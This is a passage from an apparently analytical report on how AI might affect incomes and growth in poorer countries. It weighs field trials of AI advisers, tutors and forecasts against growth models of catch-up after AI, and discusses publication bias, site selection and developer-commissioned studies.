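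This argument is persuasive for illnesses that need expensive treatment, but the survival figures alone don't prove it, because they don't separate deaths due to late diagnosis from deaths due to poor treatment. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Some of those people lacked drugs or surgery, but others received the wrong diagnosis or prescription, which better advice could prevent.

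The Telangana trial is the clearest case in which a lack of information held farmers back. Farmers who heard that the rains would come sooner than they had expected raised their spending by 31%. The researchers gave them no credit, so they must have had savings or been able to borrow elsewhere. Burlig and colleagues compare their forecast's overall effect on welfare, 0.06 standard deviations, with 0.02 for a programme of emergency loans and 0.11 for irrigation. The ranking is rough because the studies took place in different settings and measured welfare differently, but it suggests that a forecast can be worth as much as a loan to some farmers.

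A poor farmer with no savings might not have been able to act on the good news, but could still use bad news, because planting less costs nothing. Advice not to do something, such as plant a crop or take an unnecessary antibiotic, is therefore useful even where money is short. Advice that requires a purchase depends much more on access to credit, and advice to have an operation is useful only where a surgeon is available.

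### Which gains would show up in GDP

As with mobile money, many of these gains would hardly affect GDP.

| Gain | Effect on GDP |
| --- | --- |
| A farmer plants more and harvests more | Rises by the value of the harvest, minus the extra seed and fertiliser |
| A farmer plants less before a poor season and runs a small shop instead | Falls with the harvest and rises with the shop's income |
| A family has less debt or steadier meals | Little or none |
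| A clinician makes the right diagnosis in the same 11 minutes | Little or none at first |
| A patient recovers sooner and returns to work | Rises if the patient produces more |

In Telangana, a forecast of an average monsoon reduced the harvest by 25% among farmers who had been too hopeful, barely changed it in a second group and raised it by 22% among those who had been too cautious. The forecast shifted farming from the first group to the third. If the groups are similar in size and output, the average change in harvest is about −1%, which is indistinguishable from zero. The IMF's high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa includes 0.8 percentage points of productivity from better farming, and the Telangana result gives little support for attributing any of that to forecasts. Advice on seeds or pests could contribute more if it reliably raised yields.

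The effect on GDP should be largest in years with unusual weather. Suppose, for illustration, that crops make up 15% of a country's GDP and a very late monsoon cuts the harvest by 5%, which costs 0.75% of GDP. If forecasts let farmers avoid a third of that loss, GDP would be 0.25% higher that year. If such a monsoon came once in ten years, the average gain would be 0.025% of GDP a year. The gain could be smaller if millions of farmers respond to the same forecast by planting the same crop and its price falls. It could be far larger than average for a family that would otherwise have borrowed to plant a field that then failed.

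## Growth models that assume much more capable AI

Most of the small gains measured so far came from older models, such as GPT-3 in the customer-support study and GPT-4 in the Kenyan and Nigerian trials. Newer models may do far more for the same people, which is probably the best reason to think the low estimates are too low.

AI has also improved faster than most forecasters expected. In March 2025 the best models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person an hour about half the time. The evaluation organisation METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what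 happened. Todd had been more optimistic than most, predicting that models would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

These forecasts were mostly about what AI can do, which is only the first link between a tool and national income. Whether better AI would raise incomes in poor countries, or mainly in rich ones, is a separate question. The economist Daniel Björkegren and two colleagues made it the title of a November 2026 working paper, Björkegren, Lagakos and VanVuren's *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?*

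### Cheap information and cheap intelligence

In the essay *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*, Björkegren distinguishes between two things that AI makes cheap, information and intelligence. The models of about 2024 were good at finding existing information, such as how to treat a crop disease. Newer ones can increasingly plan, use other software and complete tasks with many steps, which Björkegren calls forms of intelligence. Many poorer countries are preparing for cheap information, with small models on mobile phones, while rich countries are preparing for cheap intelligence.

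Firms in rich countries are adding AI to the work of people they already employ. Managers, technicians and professionals make up 41% of workers in those countries but less than 10% in low- and middle-income countries. A tool that helps these workers can therefore help a much smaller share of the workforce in low- and middle-income countries.

Even perfect AI would run into this limit if it only did existing knowledge work. Suppose it did all of that work for nothing, and the people it replaced moved to the economy's other tasks and were just as productive there. The largest possible gain in output would be:

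gain = 1 ÷ (1 − knowledge work's share of costs) − 1

Output could rise by at most 69% if skilled workers make up 41% of the workforce, but by only 11% if they make up 10%. Both limits are probably too low, because they are based on shares of workers and skilled workers earn more than others. But the difference between them suggests that better AI for existing office work would mainly benefit rich countries.

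The case for larger gains in poor countries depends on AI doing work that nobody does there now. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people, and the United States has 37. Björkegren suggests that a small manufacturer could use AI to get designs that would otherwise take a team of industrial engineers. People with little education could hand AI a whole job, such as planning a marketing campaign, instead of asking for help with a spreadsheet. That might have suited the weaker shopkeepers in the Kenyan trial, who received plenty of suggestions but had to choose among them and carry them out. Full automation may help more people where there are few experts to assist, although economists worried about jobs in rich countries often want AI to assist workers rather than replace them.

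Björkegren also gives reasons for caution. Automated services would still need experts to oversee them, and perhaps only the better-off developing countries, such as Brazil and India, have enough. AI can't easily act in a clinic or market that keeps few digital records. More thinking may also do little where other things hold a sector back. Björkegren doubts, for example, that even millions of data scientists would do much for small farms.

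Resistance to AI may also be weaker where professions are small. A proposed law in New York state would stop chatbots from giving advice that normally requires a licence, and a country with few lawyers and doctors may have less reason to pass such a law. But patients there may also have nowhere to complain when a medical AI makes a mistake.

Full automation could also make it harder for people to become experts. According to the theoretical paper *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023), the same AI may take over routine knowledge work in a rich economy and move people to harder problems. In a poorer economy, it may be better than most local knowledge workers, take over the hard problems and move people to routine work.

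How much poor countries gain from inventions that AI makes possible elsewhere depends on what keeps them poor. Rethink Priorities discusses several explanations, including geography (disease, heat and poor soils) and governments that serve a small elite. AI that helped scientists develop a malaria vaccine or a heat-tolerant crop would ease the geographic problems, but it would not give elites a reason to share power.

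### How a delay becomes an income gap

The most explicit model of what very capable AI could mean for poorer countries is *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), by Rafael Latham-Proença of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. It assumes that AI speeds up growth in the richest economies and that poorer countries get the same boost some years later.

A fixed delay matters more when growth is fast. A country ten years behind a leading country on the same path has an income 18% lower than the leader's if the leader grows by 2% a year, and 83% lower if the leader grows by 18% a year.

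In the model, machines take over a growing share of the economy's tasks, *f*. Output is:

Y = (K ÷ f)^f × (AL ÷ (1 − f))^(1 − f)

Here K is the stock of machines, L is the number of workers and A is their productivity. As long as people still have to do some tasks, each added machine helps less than the last, because there are too few people to do those tasks. As *f* approaches 1, this limit disappears, and machines can produce more machines without needing more workers.

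The technical note, Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026), assumes that this takes 15 years and that annual growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18%. Poorer countries follow ten years behind. Once both have the full boost, the cost of the delay is:

income without the delay ÷ income with it = e^(extra growth × delay)

If AI adds 16 percentage points to annual growth and adoption is delayed by ten years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China after 25 years would be about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption. Income with immediate adoption would be higher by a factor of e^1.6, or 4.95.

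That doesn't mean people would be poorer than today. The model starts from an average income of $4,200, and its equations imply the following incomes after 25 years.

| Path | Average income |
| --- | --- |
| No boost from AI | about $7,800 |
| Boost arrives ten years late | about $22,000 |
| Boost arrives at once | about $108,000 |

Even with the delay, incomes would rise about fivefold and be nearly three times as high as without AI. Coefficient Giving puts the total shortfall from the delay at $1.2 quadrillion in present value, about 11 times annual world output. The same equations imply that more than half of the shortfall arises in the last five years of the forecast, when growth is fastest and the forecast is least certain.

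### How long the delay would be

Coefficient Giving lists four reasons for a delay in poorer countries. Rich economies do more of the office work that AI will probably automate first, and the equipment for automating physical work is expensive for countries that pay high interest rates. Complements such as reliable electricity are also scarce, and low wages make machines less worthwhile. For example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. This example exaggerates the difference, as acknowledged in the technical note, because the comparison should be based on the cost of each completed task, and a worker with poor equipment also gets less done.

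The last three reasons enter the model through one formula:

delay = years for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country will adopt them about ten years later. Past technologies had similar delays. The internet, personal computers and mobile phones reached slow-adopting countries about six to eight years after fast-adopting ones, and Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries used them less once they arrived. Latham-Proença also takes delays of 15 or 20 years seriously.

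The table applies the formula for the income gap to different delays and growth rates. The first three growth rates are the model's results if AI eventually automates 100%, 75% or 50% of the work people now do. The last is a much more cautious forecast.

| Growth reached in leading economies | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18% | 2.2 times | 5.0 times | 24.5 times |
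| 12.1% | 1.7 times | 2.7 times | 7.5 times |
| 7.7% | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 4.5% | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |

The technical note instead measures sensitivity in units of welfare, and by that measure a longer delay seems to matter less. The loss rises from 3.7 quadrillion units with a 5-year delay to 6.1 quadrillion with a 10-year delay, but only to 7.6 quadrillion with a 20-year delay. This is because the calculation stops after 25 years, although the gap in the 20-year case would keep widening for another decade.

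The formula for the delay also implies that faster progress in AI could shrink the final gap. If machine costs halved every 18 months as a result, the delay would fall from ten years to five and the gap from 5.0 to 2.2 times. The note's own test of a faster takeoff keeps the delay at ten years and produces a larger loss, although Latham-Proença acknowledges that a fast takeoff and a long delay don't fit together well.

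A fixed delay could also be too optimistic. Commenting on a draft, the researcher Rasmus Andersen objected that many countries never fully adopted earlier technologies, such as electricity. If poorer countries never automate as much of their economies as richer ones, they get a smaller boost as well as a later one, and a delay of any length accounts only for the lateness.

### Whether growth could reach 18%

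The 18% growth figure comes from a model of full automation that the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh published in 2024. In the model, each dollar of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, and people invest 56% of that output. If they invested only 25% and machines wore out more slowly, at 5% a year, each dollar of machines would have to produce 92 cents a year to give the same growth.

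Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, are "extremely bullish on AI" but consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. Explosive growth would require several things to happen together: automation spreads quickly through the whole economy, people keep spending heavily on what it produces, firms invest enough and find buyers, AI speeds up research, and cyberattacks do little economic damage.

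Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, reach a similar conclusion from the history of US automation. They argue that "weak links", the tasks that improve slowly, hold back growth even when machines get much better at everything else. Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* reports that even the bank's optimistic scenarios only lift world growth in the 2030s above its average of the 2000s. The bank puts potential growth in the 2000s at 3.6% a year.

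Coefficient Giving replies to sceptics that people who expected rapid progress in AI have been more accurate over the past five years. They have been more accurate about AI's abilities, but that is much weaker evidence about economic growth. The 18% figure also depends on robots doing most physical work, from cooking to construction, and METR's software tasks provide little evidence about whether they will. Coefficient Giving concedes that without such robots its main point becomes much less important, because poorer countries could specialise in physical goods for export.

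The model's one convincing result is that if AI greatly speeds up growth in rich countries, every year of delay elsewhere becomes very expensive. The fivefold gap is no more likely than the robots and 18% growth that produce it.

### Who would own the AI

The catch-up model leaves out trade and the ownership of AI. *What will AI do to global inequality*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes both in a simpler model. The model divides the world into a North with many skilled workers and a South with many unskilled ones, and assumes that AI can replace only skilled workers. As AI becomes abundant, skilled wages fall and unskilled wages rise. Average wages in the two regions converge because the North has more of the workers whose wages fall.

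Incomes in the North and South still diverge, because the profits from AI go to its owners. The post assumes that the North owns 80% of AI. For AI not to increase inequality between the regions, the South would have to own about two-thirds of it. It would need that much to receive the same profits per person, because most people live in the South. It now owns a low single-digit share. The South still probably gets richer in absolute terms.

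This result depends on AI companies keeping large profits. If competition pushed the price of AI down to roughly the cost of running it, most of the benefit would go to users, as noted in a footnote to the post. In the model, skills also explain all of the difference in income between countries, when they actually account for only about half of it.

The two models lead to different advice. The post recommends that poorer countries own some part of the AI supply chain whose income grows as AI improves. Hosting a foreign company's data centre would not provide this, because rent and electricity payments stay much the same however valuable AI becomes. In *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), Latham-Proença argues that helping local firms acquire machines that use AI matters more than buying shares in AI companies. Tadepalli agrees and gives self-driving tractors,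 crop-spraying drones and warehouse robots as examples. The main obstacle is money, since countries would have to import these machines while rich countries competed for the same capital.

### The World Bank's scenarios for 2035

The World Bank's less dramatic scenarios for 2035 cover how many jobs AI could affect and how many people use it, rather than growth. The bank estimates that about a third of jobs in high-income countries are exposed to generative AI today, and about half that share in low- and middle-income ones.

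| Scenario | Assumption | Exposed jobs in low- and middle-income countries, 2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate progress | Each year, 2.5% of the remaining unexposed occupations become exposed | 25% |
| Moderate progress and structural change | Workers also move into skilled services, as they did in today's rich countries | just over 30% |
| Advanced progress | Each year, 10% of the remaining occupations become exposed, including much manual work | over 50% |

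The bank considers moderate progress the most likely. The annual rates are assumptions, though, and the difference between 25% and 50% mostly depends on whether AI learns to do manual work on farms and in factories. Exposure also doesn't mean that workers benefit, since a self-driving tractor could raise a farm's output while leaving its labourers without work.

The bank argues that adoption will matter more than technical progress. Rapid progress would increase exposure about fourfold, while rapid adoption would increase the share of people using AI nearly twentyfold. But the second increase is so large mainly because the share using AI starts near zero, whereas exposure starts at a sixth and so can't rise more than sixfold.

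In the bank's rapid scenario, AI use rises in a straight line from today's level to 95% of people in 2055. A nearly 20-fold rise by 2035 implies that use starts below 2% and reaches about a third. That starting point comes from ChatGPT's mobile traffic, which leaves out most AI use in China. UNDP's figures imply about 840 million AI users in developing countries, or roughly 12% of their people. If use started at 12% and rose in a straight line to the same endpoint, it would increase a little over threefold by 2035, which is no more than the increase in exposure.

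Comparing the two also ignores that better AI is itself a reason for people to adopt it. A cheaper model that needs less skill to use would reduce the two main obstacles firms reported to the bank, cost and lack of knowledge. Better speech recognition in Hausa or Wolof would let people who can't read use AI. In Latham-Proença's model, falling machine costs cause adoption. Coefficient Giving offers the example of a Nigerian chemical plant that lacks engineers and could run with an AI's help, but doubts that such cases would outweigh the four causes of delay.

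The bank's argument is stronger for people who lack a phone, electricity or money for data, since a more capable model doesn't provide any of these. Imam and Temple recommend using AI in ways that make it cheaper for weaker economies to learn and apply new methods, instead of focusing only on access. Improvements in AI and wider adoption also multiply each other's effects. If the share of jobs exposed to AI and the share of workers using it both tripled, and use also tripled within exposed jobs, about nine times as many people would be using AI in work it can help with, before counting any increase in the time it saves each of them.

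## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Researchers who build growth models assume how quickly AI will reach poorer countries, and researchers who run trials hand out the tool themselves. Few of them observe whether a clinic or a shopkeeper hears of a tool, decides it is worth the money and keeps using it. The last column of the table gives the main link between the tool and national income that the researchers in each case had to assume.

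| Case | What they estimated or measured | Place and period | Who ran or paid for it | Link assumed, not observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trillion-dollar forecasts | GDP or value added by AI | World to 2030, Africa to 2035 | Consultancies, African Development Bank | Adoption and most of what follows it |
| Task-based estimates | Total factor productivity | United States and 52 countries, ten years | University economists, OECD, World Bank | Savings per task in poorer countries |
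| Cross-country projections | GDP, growth of industries | World over ten years; 56 economies, 2022–2023 | IMF, Bank for International Settlements | Preparedness turns into output |
| Count of jobs | Jobs that AI could help with | 135 countries, today's jobs | ILO, World Bank | Adoption and any gain in output |
| African languages | Test scores, cost of text | Up to 64 languages, 2023–2026 | Universities, AI companies | Better scores lead to useful work |
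| Business adviser | Revenue and profit | Kenya, a few months from 2023 | University researchers | Competitors lose nothing |
| Customer support | Problems solved per hour | Mainly the Philippines, 2020–2021 | University researchers with a company's data | The exporting country keeps the gain |
| Tutors | Test scores | Nigeria, six weeks; Ghana, about seven months | World Bank; researchers including one from the tutor's maker | Learning lasts and raises earnings |
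| Clinics and farms | Quality of care, patients' recovery, planting, profit | Kenya, 14 days after a visit; India, one season | Clinic company, OpenAI, outside researchers | Better advice raises output |
| Growth models | Income after 25 years | Poorer countries except China | Coefficient Giving | Every link |

The studies that report effects on GDP assume most of the links between AI use and GDP, while those that carefully measure output do so only for a worker, a school or a season's harvest. The customer-support company adopted its tool for business reasons, but it was a large American firm. The World Bank's survey measured adoption by firms in developing countries, but not its effect on output.

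### From a 15% task gain to a national one

A short calculation shows how much the missing links matter. Suppose AI makes people 15% more productive at the tasks it helps with. The national gain is then roughly:

national gain = task gain × share of workers exposed × share of those with access × share of those who use the tool well × share of their time affected

With illustrative values of 15%, 20%, 50%, 30% and 30%, the gain is 0.14%. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at these values.

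| Input | Starting value | Low value | National gain | High value | National gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task gain | 15% | 7% | 0.06% | 26% | 0.23% |
| Workers exposed | 20% | 10% | 0.07% | 30% | 0.20% |
| Access | 50% | 20% | 0.05% | 85% | 0.23% |
| Good use | 30% | 5% | 0.02% | 70% | 0.32% |
| Time affected | 30% | 10% | 0.05% | 50% | 0.23% |

Doubling any input doubles the result, so good use matters most here because it could vary most. Its range comes from Google and Fab AI, who note that voluntary take-up of new tools often stays around 5%. In their Sierra Leone trial, where teachers built Gemini into lessons, 69% of pupils used it for the intended twelve hours. Some of those pupils may not have used it well, so 70% is generous. Even so, raising good use from 30% to 70% would add more than using a better model to raise the task gain from 15% to 26%.

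The starting values imply that a worker who uses the tool well produces 4.5% more overall. This is roughly in line with the ILO's review *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (2026), in which workers report saving a few per cent of their hours. The surveys in the review come from seven countries, none of them poor, including Denmark, South Korea and Kuwait.

Using all five low values gives a national gain of less than 0.001%, and using all five high values gives 2.3%. The IMF's two productivity estimates for sub-Saharan Africa, 0.2% under current conditions and 2.1% with high adoption, fall within this range, although the higher one includes farming gains that this calculation leaves out.

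A forecast can be wrong even when its inputs are accurate, if they describe different groups of people. Half of a country's population may be offline while most of its clerks and accountants are online. If 80% of exposed workers have access, the gain rises from 0.14% to 0.22%. If those workers also produce twice as much as the average worker, it rises to 0.43%.

The formula also assigns zero gain to people who use the tool badly, but the weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial seem to have lost money. Suppose 30% of people with access become 15% more productive at the tasks concerned and another 20% become 8% less productive. The average gain among people with access is then 2.9% instead of 4.5%, and the national gain shrinks by more than a third.

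### Willing and able places

Researners need partners who can run a trial, and such partners are rarely typical. In *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* (2015), the economist Hunt Allcott measured how much this can matter, using an American programme that posts households a comparison of their energy use with their neighbours'. Opower, the company that ran the programme, had conducted 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households.

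In the first ten trials, households cut their electricity use by about 1.7%. In the next 101 they cut it by 1.26% on average, or about a quarter less. Allcott used detailed data on half a million households in the early trials to predict the later results, adjusting for differences such as electric heating, but the predictions were still 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points too high. The first power companies to take part served richer and more environmentally minded customers, who responded more, and many companies had started with the households that used the most electricity. An earlier experiment, on about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb, had found effects three to six times as large as those in the first ten trials.

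The AI trials selected their participants in similar ways. The Nigerian schools had computer labs, and the Kenyan business owners had already completed three surveys. Allcott gives a medical example that bears on AI in clinics. Two large trials of neck-artery surgery admitted only experienced surgeons whose patients had low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled afterwards, and later research found significantly higher death rates at hospitals outside the trials.

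Selection can also make a trial's result too small. Allcott points out that an organisation keen to test new ideas may already have adopted many good ones, which leaves less for the next one to improve. Penda Health, for example, had already improved its care a great deal before it used AI. Site selection is a reason to expect a different result elsewhere, usually a smaller one.

This is not a reason to prefer non-experimental methods to trials. In the energy programme, trial results from other sites predicted a site's true effect better than non-experimental estimates from the site itself did.

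### When a government takes over

Kenya provides an unusually direct test of what happens when a successful programme grows. In small trials, schools that hired extra teachers on short contracts had raised test scores at low cost. When the government planned to hire 18,000 such teachers, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues randomly divided 192 state schools into three equal groups (*Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, 2018). Each school in the first group got a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, each in the second got one through the education ministry, and those in the third got none.

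Scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, but the effect in the ministry's schools was indistinguishable from zero. The contracts were the same, and differences between the teachers explained little of the gap. Teachers in the ministry's group waited longer for their pay and received fewer monitoring visits. The national teachers' union was also demanding permanent jobs for the government's new recruits, which probably weakened the threat of not rehiring poor teachers. These explanations are less certain than the result. Of the problems with monitoring and pay, only late salaries were clearly associated with smaller gains in scores.

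The location of the school mattered much less. An earlier version of the study, *Scaling Up What Works* (2013), compared effects across Kenya's provinces and found that the earlier trials' locations gave no reason to doubt their results. A ministry that asks only whether a tool has worked in a similar country may therefore overlook the bigger risk that it will be unable to run the programme itself.

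AI should lose less of its effect than contract teachers did in such a change, because a chatbot's answers don't depend on who pays for it or whether salaries arrive on time. But people do much of the work in most AI programmes. A national version of the Benin City programme without the teachers who kept students on task might resemble the American trial in which most students seldom wrote to their AI tutor. If only 5% of pupils in Sierra Leone had reached twelve hours, and each had gained the 0.38 standard deviations that Google and Fab AI estimate for pupils who did, while the rest had gained nothing, the average gain across all pupils would have been about 0.02. A text-message service such as PROMPTS depends less on supervision, though nobody has shown that its effects persisted as it grew.

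Task gains are also smaller in the workplace than in the laboratory. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed the research and put productivity gains from AI at about 20% to 60% in controlled experiments and 15% to 30% in field experiments, with generally lower figures where researchers observed a change they had not arranged. More than 70% of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks. Gains may be smaller in the workplace partly because the tasks are harder and partly because it is difficult to fit a new tool into an existing job.

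### Which results reach print

A small trial can reliably detect only a large effect. Suppose a reminder raises the share of people who keep an appointment by 2 percentage points, but a small trial needs an estimate of at least 6 points to be statistically significant. Most such trials will fall short of that threshold. If journals publish only the trials that reach it, every published estimate will be at least three times the true effect.

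DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, measured this problem for nudges, which are small changes in how an organisation words or presents a choice. They compared trials in academic journals with all 126 trials, covering 23 million people, run by two of the largest government units in the United States that test nudges. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials. They attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. Most of the drop was therefore not a loss from scaling up, even though the government trials were larger.

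The evidence of publication bias in studies of AI at work is mixed. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, combined 1,161 estimates from 41 studies. The simple average gain is 26%, but it falls to 17% after giving more weight to precise estimates and accounting for multiple estimates from the same study. They also checked whether imprecise estimates tended to be larger, as they would be if small studies were published only when they found large gains.

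The less precise studies did tend to report larger gains. When Coupé and Wu assumed a straight-line relationship between imprecision and effect size, they estimated a gain of 7.4% for a perfectly precise study. When they assumed a curved one, the estimate was again 17%. They prefer the curve, the usual next step in this method, and conclude that there is little evidence of major bias. However, the straight line appears to fit their data better by the measure they use elsewhere to choose between models, so it would be rash to dismiss the lower figure.

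Research on AI in education has a more serious problem. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, by František Bartoš and colleagues, pooled 1,840 effects from 67 earlier reviews and found strong evidence of severe publication bias. Correcting for it reduced the average effect to 0.20 standard deviations, about a third of its original size. Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a very large loss to a very large gain.

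Other reviews, on narrower subjects, however, did not find publication bias. *LLAMA LIMA*, which covers generative AI in maths and uses a method that Bartoš helped develop, found weak evidence against publication bias and an adjusted effect of 0.50. That estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from zero to 0.72. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, found no sign of publication bias in its learning results. The West African trials are larger and more careful than most of the studies in these reviews, so corrections for publication bias apply less to them than to the general claim that AI improves learning.

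Bias also spreads when people cite weak research. In NEPC's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, the education researcher Ben Williamson says the publisher Springer Nature retracted a review of ChatGPT's benefits for students after other researchers had cited it hundreds of times.

### When developers test their own tools

Developers and their staff helped produce several of the results on AI, including GitHub's experiment with programmers, the Ghanaian maths trial, the first study at Penda and the trial in Sierra Leone. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared studies of the same educational programmes in an American government database. Studies that the developer had run or paid for found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did.

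Dividing the Sierra Leone gain of 0.26 standard deviations by 1.7, which would give 0.15, is probably too large a correction. Wolf and colleagues found some evidence that developers leave disappointing studies unpublished, but Google and Fab AI registered their trial in advance and hired an outside firm to write and run the tests. They have also promised to publish further trials as they finish them. If they publish some that show small effects or none, their positive results will deserve more trust.

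These discounts overlap, so applying them all to the same result by multiplying them together would count some of the exaggeration two or three times. For example, a developer that hides a failed trial creates both publication bias and developer bias, and a developer's favourite school is also an unusual site.

### Short trials and different scales

A trial that lasts a few weeks can overstate or understate a tool's lasting benefit. Pupils may forget what they learned, and people who try a tool because it is new may tire of it. But users also improve with practice, as the customer-support agents seem to have done. The clinic and farm trials were too short to show what happens after several years of use.

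Even results from trials of the same length can be hard to compare. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, argue that education studies should report raw effects. Suppose tutoring helps pupils answer three more questions correctly. The effect is 0.3 standard deviations in a school where scores typically differ from the average by ten questions, but 0.6 where they differ by five. A selective school, where pupils have similar scores, can therefore appear to gain twice as much from the same improvement.

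### Why some estimates are too low

The problems so far mostly make AI look more useful than it is. Others hide real gains, especially in national statistics.

GDP measures what people pay for, and many AI services are free. Suppose a market trader used to pay someone $5 to write a letter to the tax office and now uses a free chatbot. The trader is $5 better off, but GDP falls by $5 unless the trader spends the money on something else. Much of the work AI could help with is informal, and statisticians in many poor countries estimate informal output from surveys that are years apart. A rise in street traders' earnings may therefore not appear in GDP figures until years later.

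Hulten's formula leaves out services that are entirely new, because a task nobody does today has no share of GDP. If no doctor or clinical officer serves a village, a tool that gives medical advice there adds nothing to the estimated gain, however good it is.

Exposure scores and measured savings also go out of date as AI improves. In the calculation above, raising the exposed share from 20% to 30% raises the national gain by half. But newer technology may not bring larger gains. Bartoš and colleagues found no substantial difference in pupils' learning between studies published before and after 2023, although many of the later studies tested early chatbots, so this is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

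Returns can also take time to appear. When a firm adopts a major technology, it first spends time and money on training staff, organizing its records and changing how it works. Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $1 million of goods a year, and five of the workers spend the first year organizing its records for AI. Sales fall to $950,000 that year, then reach $1.08 million in the third year with the same staff. A study would find that AI had lowered productivity by 5% if it measured the first year, but raised it by 8% if it measured the third.

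The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues named this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises. Part of the dip is a measurement error, because statisticians count the five workers' wages as a cost but do not count the new records and routines as an investment, even though the firm will use them for years. Later the error reverses, because the routines help produce output but are not counted as part of the firm's capital.

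The J-curve is a good reason not to judge AI by two or three years of national accounts. It is a weaker explanation for small gains from a chatbot on a trader's phone, which needs little reorganisation. It can also become an excuse, since a technology looks the same at first whether its gains will come later or never. One way to tell the difference is to follow firms that did reorganise and see whether they outperform those that did not. In poor countries many firms may never get past the initial dip in productivity, because few banks will lend for training and record-keeping.

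### Office work and missing expertise

The evidence is most reliable for existing office work, which is scarce in poor countries. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries have high exposure to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. The gap is far narrower for jobs with any exposure.

Tools that supply missing expertise could matter much more in poor countries, but the evidence for them is weaker. AI tutors have had better results so far than the Kenyan business adviser or AI Consult. According to the World Bank, researchers have evaluated few AI health tools well enough to justify using them on a large scale.

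The difference may be partly due to whether users can check the answer. An office worker who asks for a draft letter can usually see whether it is any good. A shopkeeper without an accountant, or a patient without a doctor, needs the advice because they can't judge it. Quality therefore matters more than speed for these advice tools, but AI seems to improve it less. Coupé and Wu estimate an average gain of 22.5% in the quantity of work and 8% in its quality, though neither the quality gain nor the difference between the two gains is statistically distinguishable from zero. Better models should help, since they would make fewer errors for the user to catch.

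### Averages and the people behind them

Of the 26 papers in Coupé and Wu's collection that report who gained, 16 found larger gains for people with less skill or experience, which fits the common summary that AI helps weaker workers most. Four found that high performers gained most or that everyone gained alike. In the other six, who gained most depended on what the researchers measured.

The evidence from poorer countries is more divided. AI narrowed gaps among customer-support agents and in the Argentine experiment, but stronger businesses in Kenya and stronger pupils in Nigeria and Sierra Leone gained more. The choice of task probably explains some of the difference. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that novices tend to benefit more on simple tasks, sometimes because they submit the AI's answer unchanged, while the evidence on complex tasks is mixed. Most experiments use simple tasks,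 so they probably overstate how much AI would narrow gaps among people running farms or shops.

Cruces and colleagues point out that most studies compare workers within a single firm or occupation, where employers have already selected people with similar education. For example, a new customer-support agent in Manila and the best agent on the team may both be graduates. A study that finds AI narrows the gap between them gives little idea of how it would affect the gap between either of them and a farm labourer who left school at twelve.
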